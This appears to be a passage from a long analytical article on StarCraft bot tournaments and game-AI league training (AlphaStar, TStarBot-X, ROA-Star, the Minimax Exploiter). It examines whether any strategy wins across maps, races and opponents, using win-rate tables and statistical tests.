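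A chi-square test can check whether luck explains the differences. Suppose the map has no effect, so BananaBrain has the same chance $\hat p$ of beating a given opponent everywhere. If it wins $w_m$ of $n_m$ games on map $m$, the test adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected wins, each divided by the variance that luck would produce:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_m \frac{(w_m - n_m \hat p)^2}{n_m \hat p (1-\hat p)}.$$

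The percentages correspond to 139 wins for BananaBrain in 290 games against Stardust, or 13.9 expected wins per map. BananaBrain won 25 games on Destination, which adds 17.0 to the test's total, and 4 on Polaris Rhapsody, which adds 13.5. The total over all ten maps is 57.3. With ten maps and one estimated win rate, the test has 9 degrees of freedom, so luck alone would give a total of about 9 on average and more than 16.9 only 5% of the time. The probability of getting 57.3 or more by luck is about four in a billion. Against PurpleWave, the total is only 6.4, and luck alone would produce a total at least that high about 70% of the time.

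The test assumes that the games are independent, which isn't quite true because the bots learn. But the competition's usual format completes a round on one map before moving to the next, so gradual learning should affect all ten maps about equally. It can't easily explain 86% on one map and 14% on another. Choosing the most striking of the 36 pairs also makes a large result more likely, but not by nearly enough to explain this one. The PurpleWave result doesn't prove that the map had no effect, because 29 games per map are too few to rule out a moderate one.

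All three bots play Protoss, so they have the same units available, and any advantage a map gives the race would cancel out. The map's effect must therefore depend on something specific to BananaBrain and Stardust. Scott suspects that defenders can easily stop Stardust's main attack on Destination, where two bridges lead to each second base. He has no explanation for Stardust's similar trouble on Empire of the Sun.

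McRave and Microwave, both Zerg, also met 29 times on each map. McRave won at least 93% of the games on nine maps but only 7% on Polaris Rhapsody, an even sharper exception than in the previous pair. Its overall win rate of 89% against Microwave obscures this difference between maps. Averaging over opponents similarly obscures BananaBrain's trouble with Stardust, since BananaBrain's total win rate stayed between 81% and 91% on every map.

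A map's effect on results can be hard to separate from other causes. Microwave won 43% of the 49 games in which it failed to identify Stardust's opening, but only 4% of the other 151 games in its records. Scott suggests that Microwave's scouts failed more often when the bases were far apart, and that the distance also gave Microwave time to prepare. But Microwave's wins against Stardust were short, so an early attack may have ended those games before the scouts learned anything.

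### The opponent matters as much as the race

UAlbertaBot's results allow a similar comparison between races. It often attacked early with Zealots when it drew Protoss and with Zerglings when it drew Zerg. The table gives wins out of games played.

| Opponent | Race | UAlbertaBot's Zealot rush | UAlbertaBot's Zergling rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| BananaBrain | Protoss | 0 of 32 | 1 of 28 |
| Stardust | Protoss | 2 of 41 | 13 of 60 |
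| PurpleWave | Protoss | 0 of 22 | 4 of 16 |
| Dragon | Terran | 3 of 21 | 11 of 40 |
| Steamhammer | Zerg | 8 of 62 | 0 of 23 |
| McRave | Zerg | 62 of 108 | 56 of 82 |
| Microwave | Zerg | 59 of 82 | 30 of 82 |
| InfestedArtosis | Zerg | 95 of 97 | 91 of 104 |

The Zealot rush beats some Zerg bots and loses to others, and it seems to fail against the other races. It won 98% of its games against InfestedArtosis, the weakest bot in the field, but 13% against Steamhammer, which had a defensive plan for surviving UAlbertaBot's rushes. A bot that played only McRave and Microwave could easily overestimate how well the rush works against Zerg in general.

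Strength and race are especially hard to separate among these bots. In Scott's breakdown by race, Steamhammer won 67% of its games against Terran, 70% against Zerg and 9% against Protoss. The three Protoss bots were the three best overall, and the only Terran bot finished seventh. Steamhammer may well play badly against Protoss, but it would have scored poorly against three opponents that strong whatever their race.

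A rush's success can depend on the opponent even when the rush needs no race-specific technology. Dragon sometimes attacked with a large group of workers, which every race has, a few minutes into the game. Scott thinks anyone who is ready for this attack can beat it easily. The attack won 88% of 69 games against UAlbertaBot, 44% of 171 against Steamhammer and none of 26 against BananaBrain. Steamhammer could handle worker rushes at the very start of a game but had no special response to a late one.

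### ZZZKBot's single opening

A simple rush can still beat most of a large field. In 2015, ZZZKBot opened every game with a 4-pool, which skips economic growth, builds no workers beyond the first four before the structure that unlocks Zerglings, and attacks as early as possible. It won 1,660 of 1,890 games (87.83%) and finished second among 22 bots, according to the report of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015). Its games lasted 6:35 on average, less than half the tournament average.

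ZZZKBot played 90 games against each rival. Churchill and Kelly counted nine Terran and seven Protoss bots that year, which would mean about 810 and 630 games. ZZZKBot lost only 230 games in total. Even if all those losses had come against a single race, it would have won at least about 72% of its games against Terran and 63% against Protoss, so the rush must have worked in both matchups. Against the four other Zerg bots, the minimum calculated the same way is only 36%.

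The organisers attribute this success to most bots' inability to fight with their workers, which a player usually has to do to survive such an early attack. This flaw wasn't specific to a race or map, which explains why one opening worked across races and maps. But Djem5, a strong human Protoss player, scouted the rush, built cannons at his second base and won both games against ZZZKBot, which kept sending waves of Zerglings into the cannons.

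The organisers doubted that ZZZKBot would do as well once everyone knew its plan. By 2017 it had several rushes to choose from, and it won two competitions. InfestedArtosis still used a 4-pool in 2023, when Scott counted 35 wins in 78 games with it against PurpleWave. With the same opening, InfestedArtosis lost all 70 games against BananaBrain, all 70 against Stardust and all 30 against Dragon. It was a much weaker bot than ZZZKBot had been, so the opening doesn't explain every loss. But these figures suggest that PurpleWave was still vulnerable to the 4-pool after some other bots had fixed that weakness.

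### Cycles come and go

When different bots have different gaps, they can beat one another in a loop. Churchill and Kelly found one through the whole top ten of the 2017 competition. Using final ranks as names, each bot in this list beat the next:

$$1 > 2 > 10 > 6 > 3 > 5 > 8 > 9 > 4 > 7 > 1.$$

A long loop like this one can exist alongside a fairly clear ranking. The lower-ranked bot won in only four of the loop's ten results (10 over 6, 6 over 3, 9 over 4, and 7 over 1). One such upset would have been enough to put all ten bots in a loop, if the tenth had beaten the first and the higher-ranked bot had won every other pairing.

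Churchill and Kelly reported no real cycle of this kind in 2019. The field had shrunk by about half since 2017, which left fewer chances for an upset, and they judged its top two bots stronger than any previous entrants. Locutus won 90.24% of its games and PurpleWave 88.89%, while third place won 69.39%. Under the spinning-top picture, we would expect no cycle if the leaders had passed the skill level where styles counter one another, but two tournaments with different entrants aren't enough to show that they had.

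### Stardust, the best candidate among the bots

Stardust, the successor to Locutus, had a far better record than any of these rushes. At AIIDE in 2021, it won 1,291 of 1,350 games, or 95.63%. It won at least 84% of its games against each of its nine opponents, including Terran, Protoss and Zerg bots, and about 90% or more on each of the ten maps. Against that pool alone, it seemed to have a broken strategy for all three Protoss matchups.

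Stardust succeeded with fairly narrow play. In *Stardust*, bmnielsen describes a bot that plays only Protoss and is "mostly optimized for AI vs. AI tournaments". According to Scott's summary, it usually tries to win with one big attack. Its median win in 2023 took 10:43 and its median loss 16:51, so its opponents did better in longer games. McRave recorded the openings it recognised, and two families made up 89% of Stardust's games against it. One began with a forge and an early second base, and the other with a single gateway, the building that produces basic Protoss ground troops.

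A small repertoire doesn't by itself make a bot fragile. McRave recognised one particular opening in 97% of its games against BananaBrain and still lost 86% of them. What matters is whether an opponent has a reply, and by 2023 two opponents had replies to Stardust on certain maps. BananaBrain raised its win rate against Stardust from 16% in 2021 to 48%. PurpleWave, which hadn't entered in 2021, won 45%. Five maps appeared in both years:

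| Map | Stardust overall, 2021 | Stardust overall, 2023 | Stardust against BananaBrain, 2023 | Stardust against PurpleWave, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 96% | 71% | 14% | 0% |
| Polaris Rhapsody | 97% | 90% | 86% | 76% |
| Longinus | 90% | 89% | 55% | 79% |
| Empire of the Sun | 98% | 74% | 28% | 21% |
| Roadkill | 96% | 85% | 55% | 55% |

In 2021, Stardust did worst on Longinus, and nothing suggested a problem on Destination or Empire of the Sun. Two years later, it lost all 29 games to PurpleWave on Destination, although its win rate against the six weaker opponents still averaged over 90% on both Destination and Empire of the Sun. The maps and rules were the same, so the opponents or changes to Stardust must have exposed the weakness. A tournament can reveal the settings in which a strategy loses only if some entrant can beat it in those settings.

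Some of the catching up happened during the 2023 competition. Scott had expected Stardust to win because its author had greatly improved it, but its results declined after round 50 and BananaBrain passed it at about round 145. Stardust also learned, but less successfully than its rivals. Microwave, for example, tried 37 openings in its last 200 games against Stardust and won with only one, a fast Zergling attack that succeeded in 27 of 128 games. It tried each of the others no more than eight times, so some of them might have won occasionally if tried more often.

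Stardust still won more than half its games against every opponent. BananaBrain finished ahead, with a win rate of 84.54% to Stardust's 83.43%, because it beat most of the weaker bots more often. UAlbertaBot had a similar result in 2015, when it was the only bot to win most of its games against every rival but came fourth.

Scott's own record of more recent competitions, Steamhammer's *tournament history*, lists the bot as sixth of ten in 2024, with a 51% win rate, and sixth of eleven in 2025, with 49%, when it played a random race. These two averages aren't enough to tell whether any rival had a plan that worked on every map. AIIDE's *call for starcraft ai competition* (2026) announces the eighteenth competition, but Scott was still finishing his entry in October 2026, so there are no results yet.

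Scott's page on the bot, *Steamhammer*, shows that it is weaker when it plays a random race than when it plays only Zerg. On BASIL, a ladder for Brood War bots, the 2026 version has an Elo rating of 2806 with a random race and 2929 with Zerg. A bot with that rating advantage would be expected to win about two games in three against the lower-rated one. In the previous series of versions, its best race was Protoss, so the gap reflects how well Scott has programmed each race at least as much as any advantage the game gives Zerg.

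## How training searches for exploits

Programmers devised most of the openings in those competitions. A learning agent has to discover its plans by playing, and the plans it finds depend on its opponents.

### Why self-play goes in circles

If an agent learns the invented game of rush, expand and defend by playing only against its current self, it can cycle from expanding to rushing to defending and back to expanding, as in rock-paper-scissors.

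The agent can also forget how to stop a rush. While it and its copy both defend, no game contains a rush, so training doesn't reward that skill. The same network weights control everything the agent does, so changes that improve the rest of its play can gradually ruin its response to a rush. In StarCraft that response takes many well-timed actions, so relearning it takes a lot of training.

A remedy called fictitious self-play trains the agent against all its earlier versions equally often. Some of those versions rush, so the agent has to keep its defence against rushes. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of versions approaches a Nash equilibrium if each new version is a best response to the earlier ones.

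*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar and why it changed the practice of picking opponents uniformly at random from an agent's old versions. An agent soon beats most of its old versions in almost every game and learns little from beating them again. Strong counter-strategies are rare, so a uniform draw seldom includes one. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its games against each of 99 old opponents, but only 20% against a new one with an unusual rush. Under uniform draws, it still wins about 98% of its games and meets the rush in an average of one game out of a hundred.

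### Choosing harder opponents

DeepMind's replacement, prioritised fictitious self-play, chooses opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If $x_B$ is the agent's win rate against opponent $B$, the chance of drawing $B$ from a set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$\Pr(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(x_C)}.$$

The usual weighting is $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With $p = 2$, each of the 99 old opponents has a weight of $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, and the new one has $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The agent would then meet the unusual rush in about 98% of its games until its defence improved.

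This weighting pushes the agent to raise its lowest win rate instead of its average, and the lowest win rate determines whether a strategy is broken. But training measures win rates only against opponents already in the league.

A beginner also learns little from an opponent that beats it in nearly every game. DeepMind therefore used a second weighting, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, for exploiters and struggling main agents. It favours opponents about as strong as the agent itself. The table compares the two weightings for four invented opponents, again with $p = 2$.

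| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Uniform draw | $f_{\text{hard}}$ | $f_{\text{var}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25% | 0% | 2% |
| 60% | 25% | 9% | 56% |
| 20% | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| 2% | 25% | 55% | 5% |

### The agents in AlphaStar's league

Twelve agents learned at the same time. Each race had one main agent (the one DeepMind wanted to make as strong as possible), one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The system periodically saved a copy of each agent and added it to the league as an opponent that no longer learned. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 of these copies.

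A main agent played 35% of its games against the latest main agents of all three races. Another 50% were against saved players of every kind, with harder opponents chosen more often. The last 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that it could no longer beat, or against the latest main agents if there were none. The system saved a copy of the main agent every 2 billion steps, and the agent kept learning without ever being reset.

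Each main exploiter was trained only to beat the main agents. A new exploiter usually lost, so while its chance of winning was below 20%, it played half its games against older copies of the main agents. The system saved a copy of the exploiter once it beat each of the three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps if it never did. The exploiter then restarted from the network that imitated human players. Since each main exploiter played a single race, it could finish early only by winning in all three of that race's matchups.

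League exploiters trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. They played against all the saved players, and the system saved a copy of a league exploiter when it had beaten every one of them in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps. The exploiter then had a 25% chance of being reset to the imitation network. No main exploiter trained against the league exploiters, so their own strategies could have many weaknesses. A winning strategy might still lose to a simple reply that none of its opponents used.

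### How human games guide the search

An agent rarely learns to use a new kind of army through practice alone. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that already handles ground units well. If it builds a few flying units, it handles them badly and loses more often, so training discourages it from building them again. It would need to take thousands of suitable actions in a row to discover that flying units can win.

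DeepMind used human replays to overcome this obstacle. From each replay it extracted a summary, called $z$, of one player's strategy. The summary lists the first 20 buildings and units in order, and all the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In many training games, a main agent received one of these summaries and extra reward for following it. Part of that reward depended on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human one. Training also penalized all the agents when their action choices drifted away from those of the imitation network.

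The agents could therefore practise a cannon rush or an early air attack before either helped them win, but openings that no human plays remained harder to discover.

### What each part contributed

To measure how much each part contributed, DeepMind trained smaller versions of AlphaStar with some parts missing. These experiments used only Protoss-versus-Protoss games on one map, Kairos Junction, and stopped after 10 billion steps. The first set varied the choice of opponents and had no exploiters.

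| Opponents in training | Elo against a fixed set of test agents | Lowest win rate against the agent's own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The win rates in the last column are averages over the course of training. Elo ratings don't reflect most of the difference between self-play alone and the best method. Self-play alone came within 21 points of the best method, but its agent typically lost more games than it won against one of its own past versions.

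Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. DeepMind also compared whole leagues, with each using its best mix of players against the other. The league scored 6% with main agents only, 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Exploiters clearly helped in this setting, but the test agents included some league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training, which may favour a main agent that has practised against similar opponents.

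Human data mattered even more, because the search that the exploiters refined hardly worked without it. An agent trained without human data reached 149 Elo, below the built-in AI's "very easy" level, which rated 418. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1020, adding a penalty for drifting away from that network raised it to 1400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1540.

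DeepMind also varied the limit on the agent's speed. Doubling the limit lowered the agent's rating from 1540 to 1411, and removing it lowered the rating to 1392. DeepMind suggested that the faster agents may have spent their training on unit control instead of learning more strategies. If that is right, an easy advantage in control can keep training from finding other exploits.

### What the search missed

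The AlphaStar paper shows which units the Protoss agents built, though it doesn't list the strategies that exploiters won with. The Protoss exploiters switched quickly between different armies, while the main agents did not. Many of the exploiters' plans worked only against particular opponents. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 contained only main agents.

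There were more exploiters than main agents, so some of this gap is expected. With about 264 main agents in a league of 900, roughly 3 million trios contain only main agents and 118 million contain at least one exploiter. That means cycles appeared in about 2.5% of the trios with an exploiter and in less than 0.01% of the others. This is what we'd expect if exploiters mostly find narrow counters while main agents learn to deal with all of them.

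Main exploiters became less successful over the 44 days. DeepMind takes this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, and also cites their steady improvement in a separate test against 17 hand-picked strategies. But each main exploiter trained for at most 4 billion steps before starting again, while a main agent accumulated about 190 billion. The exploiters would have looked equally unsuccessful if the main agents still had weaknesses that take longer to learn to exploit.

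The choice of maps narrowed the search further. Blizzard changed its map pool shortly before AlphaStar's games against people, and DeepMind used only the four maps that the old and new pools shared instead of retraining the agents. No exploiter had trained on the new maps. Training could also miss a weakness on a familiar map, because the rule for saving an exploiter depends on its overall win rate. An exploiter that won 90% of games on one map and 40% on three others would average only 52.5%, below the 70% threshold.

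League training didn't fully prepare AlphaStar for at least one opening. It lost some games against people to cannon rushes, although DeepMind gave a cannon rush as one example of its 17 test strategies. Evidently, practising against one version of a strategy doesn't guarantee a defence against a human's version.

### TStarBot-X: a smaller league and its rushes

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent copied AlphaStar's league with far less computing power (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020, *TStarBot-X*). They trained only on Zerg-versus-Zerg games on one map, Kairos Junction, with one main agent and four exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on either a Zergling rush or an early Roach attack.

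Neither attack can be unbeatable in a mirror matchup. Han and colleagues blame too little exploration. The exploiters restarted from a weak imitation network and had too few training steps to catch up with the main agent, so it rarely faced a good counter to its rush.

To solve this, they gave exploiters more varied starting points and more time. They trained six extra imitation networks on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or a worker rush. They also let an exploiter begin a new training period from a saved version that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If several versions qualified, the exploiter took the one closest to 50%, and if none did, it went back to its imitation network. An exploiter could therefore keep developing a promising plan for several periods before it was good enough.

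Hand-written rules also nudged the main agent towards some basic replies, such as building the detectors it needs against Lurkers, which attack from underground. In the final 15 days, another penalty kept its play in the first four minutes of each game close to how it had played about 12 hours earlier. This let it move gradually away from the weak imitation network.

After 57 days, the main agent won more than half its games against each of the league's 583 models except a few of the newest exploiters. It changed its army to suit the opponent, for example making many Hydralisks, which can shoot flying units, against Mutalisks. It won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked human players, but 24 of those wins were against two players who specialised in other races. The researchers did not test the exploiters on another map or in another matchup.

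Han and colleagues also examined AlphaStar's games against people. In every Zerg-versus-Zerg game, AlphaStar fought with only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers (which develop from Roaches) and Queens, but it used a few other units against Terran and Protoss. Han and colleagues suggest that exploration is especially hard in Zerg-versus-Zerg games and that training with all three races makes a league more varied. The smaller league may therefore play narrowly partly because it trained on only one matchup.

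### ROA-Star: telling exploiters where to look

In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues, another Tencent team, reported the same problem in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss-versus-Protoss games on the map Kairos Junction, and its exploiters did worse against the main agent as training went on. Their own system, ROA-Star, assigns most exploiters a specific human strategy from a set of 193.

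Half the time, a restarting exploiter begins from the imitation network and receives a strategy that the main agent has trouble following. It then looks for plans that the main agent has barely learned. In another 30% of cases, it begins as a copy of the main agent, receives a strategy that the main agent already wins with often, and looks for small improvements in execution. In the remaining 20% of cases, the exploiter chooses its own plans, as AlphaStar's exploiters did.

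AlphaStar used edit distance to reward agents for following a build order, but agents could score well by building the common units and skipping the critical ones. A league can therefore appear to have tested an opening that its agents never properly played. ROA-Star's reward counts correct steps only up to the first mistake, so training pushes the agent towards the step it missed. Huang and colleagues compared the two rewards on six unfamiliar build orders of up to 20 steps. Exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never completed the final step of any of them, while those trained with ROA-Star's got it right 50% to 80% of the time once they had completed the earlier steps.

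ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building out of sight, and they earn a small reward for scouting that improves the prediction. After five days of training, this raised the win rate against one Stalker attack from 22% to 52%. The win rate rose by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other plans.

The main comparison used agents after ten days of training. Each main agent played every model from both leagues.

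| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any model | 1% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% of its games overall but lost almost every game to one opponent. ROA-Star won at least 44% of its games against every opponent. Each agent had trained against only one of the two leagues, so each faced some unfamiliar opponents in the test. The rebuilt AlphaStar also had much less training than DeepMind's, so its worst result is weak evidence of how exploitable the original was.

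After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professional Protoss players, who could study replays and change their plans between games. It won 32 of the 60 games. It started ahead of all three, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a plan that consistently beat it, though more games might have changed that. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on the map Kairos Junction, and nobody tested ROA-Star's exploiters on other maps or in other matchups.

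### How often the exploiters succeeded

None of these three papers gives the share of exploiters that passed the 70% mark, but the number of saved models allows a rough estimate. When an exploiter succeeds early, another can start sooner, so frequent early successes should produce more saved models.

In AlphaStar's league, 4 billion training steps took about a day. If every exploiter used its full training time for each model, the three main exploiters, at one day per model, would produce 132 models over 44 days, and the six league exploiters, at half a day per model, would produce 528. The table compares this total of 660 with the number of models actually saved and repeats the calculation for the other leagues.

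| League | Exploiter models expected if none finished early | Exploiter models saved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | about 660 | about 640 |
| TStarBot-X | about 456 | 452 |
| ROA-Star | about 552 | 547 |

No league has a surplus. A few dozen early successes could go undetected, because the training speeds are approximate and an exploiter that succeeded shortly before its deadline would barely change the count. But most exploiters seem to have used all or nearly all of their time.

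The standard was hard to meet, especially for league exploiters, which had to beat every saved player. An exploiter that won 55% of its games had still found something useful, and the system saved it at the deadline. Still, the counts suggest that these searches seldom found a plan that quickly beat the main agent by a wide margin. In AlphaStar's league, such a plan would also have had to win in three matchups.

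### The Minimax Exploiter: using the opponent's own judgement

If exploiters run out of time, another solution is to make them learn faster. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, do this by using the main agent's own estimate of how well it is doing. An exploiter normally has to wait until the end of the game for its reward. The Minimax Exploiter also receives a small signal after each action:

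$$R_{\text{minimax}} = R - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q(s', a).$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $Q(s', a)$ is the return the main agent expects from taking action $a$ there. The small number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the signal, which disappears when the game ends. If the exploiter's action leaves the main agent expecting to lose, the exploiter learns immediately that the action was probably good. The researchers shift the signal so that it is never positive, because an exploiter might otherwise prolong the game to collect it.

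Researchers tested the Minimax Exploiter on noughts and crosses, Connect 4, an Atari boxing game and the fighting game *For Honor*, but not on StarCraft, so the results don't cover StarCraft's races or maps. In *For Honor*, both fighters were always the same type of knight, and an exploiter counted as successful when it won 85% of its duels against the current main agent. The Minimax Exploiter succeeded 11 times in each of three 24-hour runs, while the best run with any other reward had nine successes. In a comparison lasting more than 100 hours, it succeeded 16 times and the ordinary exploiter 13 times. The lower rate of success in the longer comparison suggests that exploits became harder to find as the main agent improved.

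Training with the better exploiters also produced a better main agent. It won 66% to 80% of 1,000 duels against each of three main agents trained with other exploiters. This comparison used the best run of each kind, so it may overstate the usual benefit. Bairamian and colleagues expect the method to also work between different types of fighter, but they leave testing this to future work.

The method may be least useful for the weaknesses that matter most, because a main agent with a blind spot often overestimates its chance of winning. For example, if it has never learned that the first cannons of a cannon rush are dangerous, it ignores them and its estimate stays high. The extra signal then discourages the exploiter from building cannons, and only the final result can correct this. The Connect 4 experiment shows a simpler version of the problem. An exploiter that relied entirely on an inaccurate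 estimate lost most of its games, while one that also learned from the results did well.

### A strong agent without a population

Exploiters aren't always necessary to top a ranking. An agent presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 was trained without a population of agents and reached first place on the leaderboard of Generals.io, an online strategy game. Players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy general. As in StarCraft, a fog hides most of what the opponent does.

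The result shows that an agent can play a game with hidden information very well without training in a league. This fits the AlphaStar experiments, in which self-play alone came close to the best rating among the methods without exploiters. But a leaderboard measures results against the people who happen to play, and self-play's main fault in those experiments was poor worst-case performance, which its rating barely reflected. A first-place agent could have the same fault if its opponents hadn't found a plan that beats it or didn't use that plan often.

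Generals.io is also a much smaller game. Both players have the same kind of army, so there are no matchups between races, and a single agent has far fewer openings to remember. The game normally generates a new map for each match, which may discourage plans that depend on one layout and partly replace the varied opponents of a league. AlphaStar's exploiters improved its results in a game with many more ways to win, so the two findings are compatible. To learn whether the Generals.io agent needed exploiters, researchers would have to train it with and without them and compare the two versions' worst results.

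## What trained agents have played

In December 2018, DeepMind tested an early version of AlphaStar against two professionals on one map in one matchup. In 2019, a later version played anonymous opponents on the online ladder with all three races. The 2018 scores were more impressive, but the 2019 games are better evidence on whether AlphaStar's strategies work in many settings.

### Ten wins in one setting

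The professionals were Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the map CatalystLE. AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 and then, after another week of training, beat MaNa 5–0. DeepMind ranked MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO's main race was Zerg, though he also played Protoss at the level of Grandmaster, the ladder's top league.

DeepMind used a different agent for each game of a match. It calculated a Nash equilibrium among all the agents in the training league and drew the agents from that mixture. A player who spotted a weakness in one game might therefore not find it in the next.

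The mixture of agents in the equilibrium is evidence against a single best strategy. If one agent had won more than half its games against every other agent in the league, the equilibrium would have contained only that agent, but it contained enough agents to use a different one in each game of a five-game match.

If we treat the whole mixture as one strategy, these ten games are the best evidence that AlphaStar found a broken strategy. A system that wins 70% of its games would win ten in a row only about 3% of the time, so AlphaStar's true win rate against these two players was probably high. But the games covered only one matchup on one map, and neither player faced the same agent twice, so they couldn't try a different response to it. This version of AlphaStar also had looser limits on its view and speed than the later version.

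Some of the agents' plans surprised the professionals. TLO said that AlphaStar turned well-known strategies on their head and showed him others he hadn't thought of. One such plan was to build more workers than a base can use efficiently. The extra workers add little income at first, but they can replace losses or move to a new base as soon as it opens. In another, the agent sacrificed two Oracles, which are flying Protoss units, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

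Building extra workers doesn't depend on the map or on a mistake by the opponent, and every race has workers, so this habit might carry over to other maps and matchups. But it is only a small part of a strategy, and an opponent can copy it. Only Protoss players can build Oracles.

Agents favoured much cruder plans early in the league's 14 days of training. DeepMind reports that very quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templar were popular then, but that agents dropped these risky strategies as training progressed. The rushes presumably won only until most agents had a good defence against them. Someone who looked only at the first few days might have concluded that cannon rushes were close to unbeatable in this setting.

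DeepMind built some of the variety into the league by giving agents different goals. Some agents, for example, earned a reward for building more of a particular unit, so an unusual army may reflect that reward rather than an advantage the agent had found.

### How MaNa won the rematch

After losing earlier, MaNa won an exhibition match against a prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. He flew Immortals into AlphaStar's base in a transport, picked them up when the defenders arrived, and then came back. AlphaStar's army kept turning back to deal with the transport, which delayed its attack and gave MaNa time to build a stronger army.

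The camera version of AlphaStar that lost to MaNa was a prototype trained for only seven days. DeepMind put it above 7000 on its internal version of the ladder rating, almost level with the version that had no camera. A player rated 500 points lower should still win about one game in five, so one loss doesn't prove that estimate wrong. But MaNa won by repeating a manoeuvre that the agent kept answering badly, so a second game might well have gone the same way. The internal rating was based on games against other agents in the league, so it couldn't reflect a weakness that none of them exploited.

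After his earlier 5–0 loss, MaNa said his play relied heavily on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Some of a professional's usual tricks may fail against an agent because they rely on the habits of particular opponents, which is also why bots' tricks fail against other bots.

### Three races on the ladder

The version of AlphaStar that played on the ladder in 2019 had a separate network for each race. Vinyals and colleagues tested it at three stages: after it had learned to imitate human games, after 27 days of league training, and after all 44 days. It played under anonymous accounts, and Blizzard's matchmaking system chose its opponents from players who had agreed to take part. The four maps were Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy.

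Each of the final agents played 30 games. Their ratings put AlphaStar in the Grandmaster league with every race, so its strength was not limited to one race. It ranked above 99.8% of a comparison group of about 90,000 players on the European server, but up to 180 of them still had higher ratings.

A model from Blizzard turns a difference in ratings into an expected result. With the settings that Vinyals and colleagues used, a player rated $r$ beats a player rated $r'$ with probability

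$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r-r'}{568}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. To check their method, the researchers applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got a rating of 6334. The table uses their formula to estimate how each agent would do against an opponent with that rating.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating after imitation | Final rating | Expected win rate against an opponent rated 6334 |
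|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3607 | 6275 | 46% |
| Terran | 3947 | 6048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 3544 | 5835 | 19% |

By these estimates, a player of TLO's strength would win more than half the games against each agent. This is evidence that none of the agents had found a broken strategy, at least not one that works in most settings, because an agent with such a strategy should win most of its games against any competent opponent.

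The estimates are rough, because a rating based on 30 fairly even games has a standard error of about 130 points. The Protoss agent may really have been stronger than TLO. Its lead of 227 points over the Terran agent could easily be luck, but its lead of 440 points over the Zerg agent is harder to attribute to luck.

The ladder results also broadly fit the rating model. According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar's chance of winning changed with the gap in ratings much as it did for human players rated above 6000. If AlphaStar had relied on a trick that nobody could answer, it should have beaten stronger opponents more often than the model predicts. But the final agents played only 90 games, so a trick that worked in just a few settings might not have shown up.

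### What the ladder shows by matchup

The final Protoss agent won all its games against Terran players. This is the most lopsided result the paper reports for any matchup, but Vinyals and colleagues warn that the data for each race are limited. If the opponents' races were evenly spread, the agent played only about ten games against Terran. An agent that wins 74% of such games would still win ten out of ten about 5% of the time.

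There were also nine chances for a perfect record, since each of the three agents could meet each of the three races. If AlphaStar won 70% of its games in all nine pairings and played ten games in each, the chance of a perfect record in at least one pairing would be about 23%. At a 60% win rate, it would be about 5%. So the result may reflect a real advantage over Terran players, but it is weak evidence that AlphaStar had a plan they couldn't counter.

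The maps divide the sample further. Four maps and nine pairings give 36 combinations, so the 90 games average 2.5 per combination. The ladder test therefore covered many more settings than the matches against TLO and MaNa, but it included too few games in nearly all of them to measure performance well.

Opponents also had little chance to adapt to AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues wanted to measure its strength under stable conditions, and they state that their test did not directly measure how exploitable it was in repeated play. They stopped the midpoint test after the agents' anonymity broke down, though the agents' ratings were still rising, and spread the final test's games over several accounts.

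An agent's rating against opponents who don't know they are playing it can fall once they find out. ROA-Star, a later agent from Tencent, won less often against three professionals when they studied it. AlphaStar's final agents never faced a comparable test on the ladder, so their results are weak evidence of whether a prepared opponent could have beaten them regularly.

### Openings and reported weaknesses

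In many training games, DeepMind gave the main agents a human opening to follow, but on the ladder they chose their own. The AlphaStar paper doesn't list the openings they used there or how often each one won. It does chart the units the Protoss agent built in games against itself, before and after league training. The clearest published example of a habit is the narrow choice of units that Tencent's researchers noticed in AlphaStar's Zerg-versus-Zerg games. Such a habit could be a strength, or just a plan that training never gave the agent a reason to abandon.

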